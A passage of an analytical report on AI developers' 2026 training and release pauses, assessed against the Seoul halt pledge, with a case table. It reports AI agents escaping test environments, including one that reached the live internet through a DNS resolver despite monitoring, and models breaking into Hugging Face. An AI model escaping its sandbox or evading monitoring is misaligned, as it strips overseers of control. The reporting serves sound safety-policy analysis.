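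Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge Security, thinks such limits do more harm than good. He told Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, that attackers already use freely downloadable models that have similar abilities and have been stripped of their refusals. If that were true, restricting Astra would mainly handicap defenders. But it seems doubtful that those models have similar abilities, because even OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt to break into the British network that both Astra models breached.

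### The US government's interventions in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models under export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), a timeline of the company's previous six months, called the episode a "White House shutdown".

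The government made this decision, so it was not an invocation of the pledge. The pledge depends on a company finding its own safeguards inadequate, and a company can comply with an order without finding that. Such an order is also much more powerful than the pledge, because it applies even to a company that believes its models are safe.

OpenAI's initially limited release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, comes a little closer to the pledge. A company can refuse a request, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, which put the model over a stated threshold. But OpenAI limited the release because of the request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the government's approach as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), although an executive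 order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. If Lawfare is right, OpenAI may have had little choice but to comply.

### OpenAI's second training pause

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer after its models broke into Hugging Face. The company then tightened the security of its test environments, but on 20 September an AI agent got out again. The agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent found it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use.

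The agent seems to have done little damage, but its actions disproved an assumption behind OpenAI's safety case. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the affected training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work would resume once OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run its own attacks on the system to look for others.

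OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause began after the day of the incident but before OpenAI published its report on 25 September, so it lasted between six and eleven days.

Unlike the summer pause, this one came after OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, so the company's most capable models were almost certainly over a stated threshold. A company that continues work on such a model relies on its safeguards to keep the risk tolerable, and should stop if one of them fails. OpenAI did stop, in effect invoking the pledge to halt, but it presented the pause as another response to an accident, giving the failed safeguard as its reason and not connecting the pause to the threshold.

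The incident also changed what OpenAI asks for before training continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases. If it makes this a rule, training will stop by default whenever nobody can justify continuing, which would be stricter than stopping only when a model reaches a threshold.

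### Anthropic's delays in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced one delay to training, two delays to deployment and a new waiting period. Pretraining, in the first row, is the initial and usually largest stage of training.

| Measure | What Anthropic held back | Reason Amodei gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, from November to at least January | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment |
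| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models |
| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model within the company | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" in research on more capable ones | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI |

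The six-week delay applies only to training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The release pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the filters improve.

Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. Amodei did not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Seoul Commitments when he announced the delay or when he explained the release pause.

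Still, the training delay meets most of the test. Earlier in November, Anthropic had told investors that its threshold for automated research was met, based partly on models it expected to build, presumably including the delayed one. Its policy recommends much stronger security for the weights of such models. Anthropic judged its protections too weak, and improving security was one of the two purposes of the delay. But it did not say that it postponed training because of the threshold.

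Leaving the threshold out benefits Anthropic because a voluntary delay sets no precedent. If Anthropic had stopped because of a rule, it would have to explain itself the next time it met the threshold and carried on. The omission also fits the current policy, which allows Anthropic to pause alone but no longer commits it to doing so.

The release pause best matches the half of the pledge that concerns deployment. Anthropic tested its safeguards, found them below the standard it thought necessary and postponed some launches. But Amodei did not name the models, the standard or a threshold. Misuse filters guard against help with both weapons and cyberattacks, and Anthropic's policy has a threshold only for weapons, so it is unclear whether a threshold was involved.

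Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the halt pledge's, which applies to any single model that a company cannot make safe, even if the company is confident about the next one.

Amodei also wants legal restrictions. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he proposed slowing development by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This resembles the halt pledge, but with government enforcement. CyberScoop reports that he prefers this to limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, because it rewards them for making their technology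 safer.

### How much the delay achieves

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the 42 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the run that starts in January can presumably use what the researchers have learned by then.

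The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if it stayed in force throughout the period when AI rapidly improves itself. The second delay is longer than 14 days, probably because the wait applies to each new model. Amodei proposed that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges.

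These estimates measure how soon dangerous models arrive, but the halt pledge is about whether a company can make a model safe. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the risk considerably even though the model arrives barely later. Nobody outside the company can say yet whether Anthropic will use the time that way.

Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he doubts that one or two years is enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. He also prefers limits on computing power to Amodei's thresholds. Given the current state of risk assessment, he expects decisions to block particular models to involve contested judgement calls. A limit on computing power avoids some of these disputes, since an inspector could in principle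 count chips, but it would slow a careful company as much as a careless one.

Others doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be outrageous enough for someone inside the company to expose it. A third pointed to sacrifices beyond the delay, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

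Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives little sign that shareholders punish a company for a short pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not, or is forced into its choice in ways that are hard to see from outside. A six-week delay accompanied by a rising share price probably falls short of the long and damaging pause that he said would prove him wrong about the company.

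Sam Altman of OpenAI and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded with an essay later the same day. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, they suggested shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. The proposals she describes would apply to the whole industry and did not include a new pause by OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

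### Why outsiders would miss a secret halt

Outsiders have almost no way to tell when a company halts a model it has not announced. They do not know which models are in training or when they are due, so they cannot distinguish a model that was too dangerous to finish from one that was disappointing, too expensive or merged into its successor. The Seoul Commitments do not require companies to announce a halt, and a company may have reasons not to. An announcement would reveal to rivals how capable its models have become and that it has fallen behind schedule, and it might lead people to ask how well the company is guarding the weights it already has.

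Even when companies disclosed halts, they often did so late or without details. OpenAI's two-week summer pause began in late July, but the company did not disclose it until 18 August, after it had ended. Anthropic's limit on internal use of a frontier model became public only through one sentence in Amodei's essay, which did not name the model or say when the restriction began.

The less likely halts are to become public, the weaker the evidence that none have happened. Suppose companies had secretly halted three models. If each halt had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all three would still be unknown is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be 0.8³, or about 51%. The real chance of a halt becoming public is unknown, though a company that stops for safety reasons can usually expect some praise for saying so.

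Telling the government would help even if the public never found out. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Because the disclosure was voluntary, another company could have kept quiet. Outside evaluators may eventually make it harder to hide a halt or fake one. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have. These evaluators could probably tell whether a training run had stopped, but the public would benefit only if they were free to say so.

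### The cases compared

OpenAI is the only signatory to announce that it stopped work on a model because of a threshold. The others did not necessarily break the pledge. Anthropic delayed its work without naming a threshold, eight signatories never published a framework, and some have no model near the frontier. The rest may have judged that their models were below their thresholds or that their safeguards were sufficient. But according to CyberScoop, Google and Meta were among the companies whose models escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026, so the problems that led OpenAI to stop training were not unique to it.

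No company has publicly cited the Seoul Commitments as its reason for stopping. OpenAI cited its own Preparedness Framework when it paused work on Astra, and Anthropic cited no rule. A company might keep the pledge without mentioning it, by following a framework written to fulfil it. But OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, five months before Seoul, so it might have paused work on Astra even if it had never signed the pledge.

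The table applies the test to every case, including the models that companies released with safeguards.

| Case | Stated threshold? | Reached or not ruled out? | Safeguards judged insufficient? | Stopped for these reasons? | Invocation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Not ruled out | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes | Treated as reached | No | No | No |
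| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not in the voluntary policy | Does not apply | Probably, for public release | No, restricted by choice | No |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Not the basis | Not the basis | Not by Anthropic, as far as is known | No, government order | No |
| GPT-5.6, limited at first | Yes | Reached (High) | Unclear | No, government request | No |
| OpenAI training pause, July to August 2026 | Yes | Not yet found | Yes | No, Hugging Face break-in | No |
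| Some work on Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Not ruled out | Yes | Yes | In part |
| OpenAI's largest training run, August 2026 | Yes | Not ruled out for Astra | Yes | Partly, also the break-in | In part |
| GPT-6 Astra release, September 2026 | Yes | Reached | No | No | No |
| OpenAI training pause, September 2026 | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | No, failed network control | In substance |
| GPT-6.2 Astra release, November 2026 | Yes | Reached | No | No | No |
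| Anthropic release pause, announced November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No threshold named | Unclear |
| Anthropic limit on internal use, announced November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for full use | No threshold named | Unclear |
| Anthropic training delay, November 2026 | Yes | Declared met | Yes | No threshold named | In substance |

In every voluntary stop in the table, the safeguards were not ready yet. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra even as it paused work on the model. Anthropic plans to start its delayed run in January if its protections have improved enough. The halt pledge was written for a worse situation, in which mitigations "cannot" keep a model's risks below the threshold. No company has yet said publicly that it has such a model.
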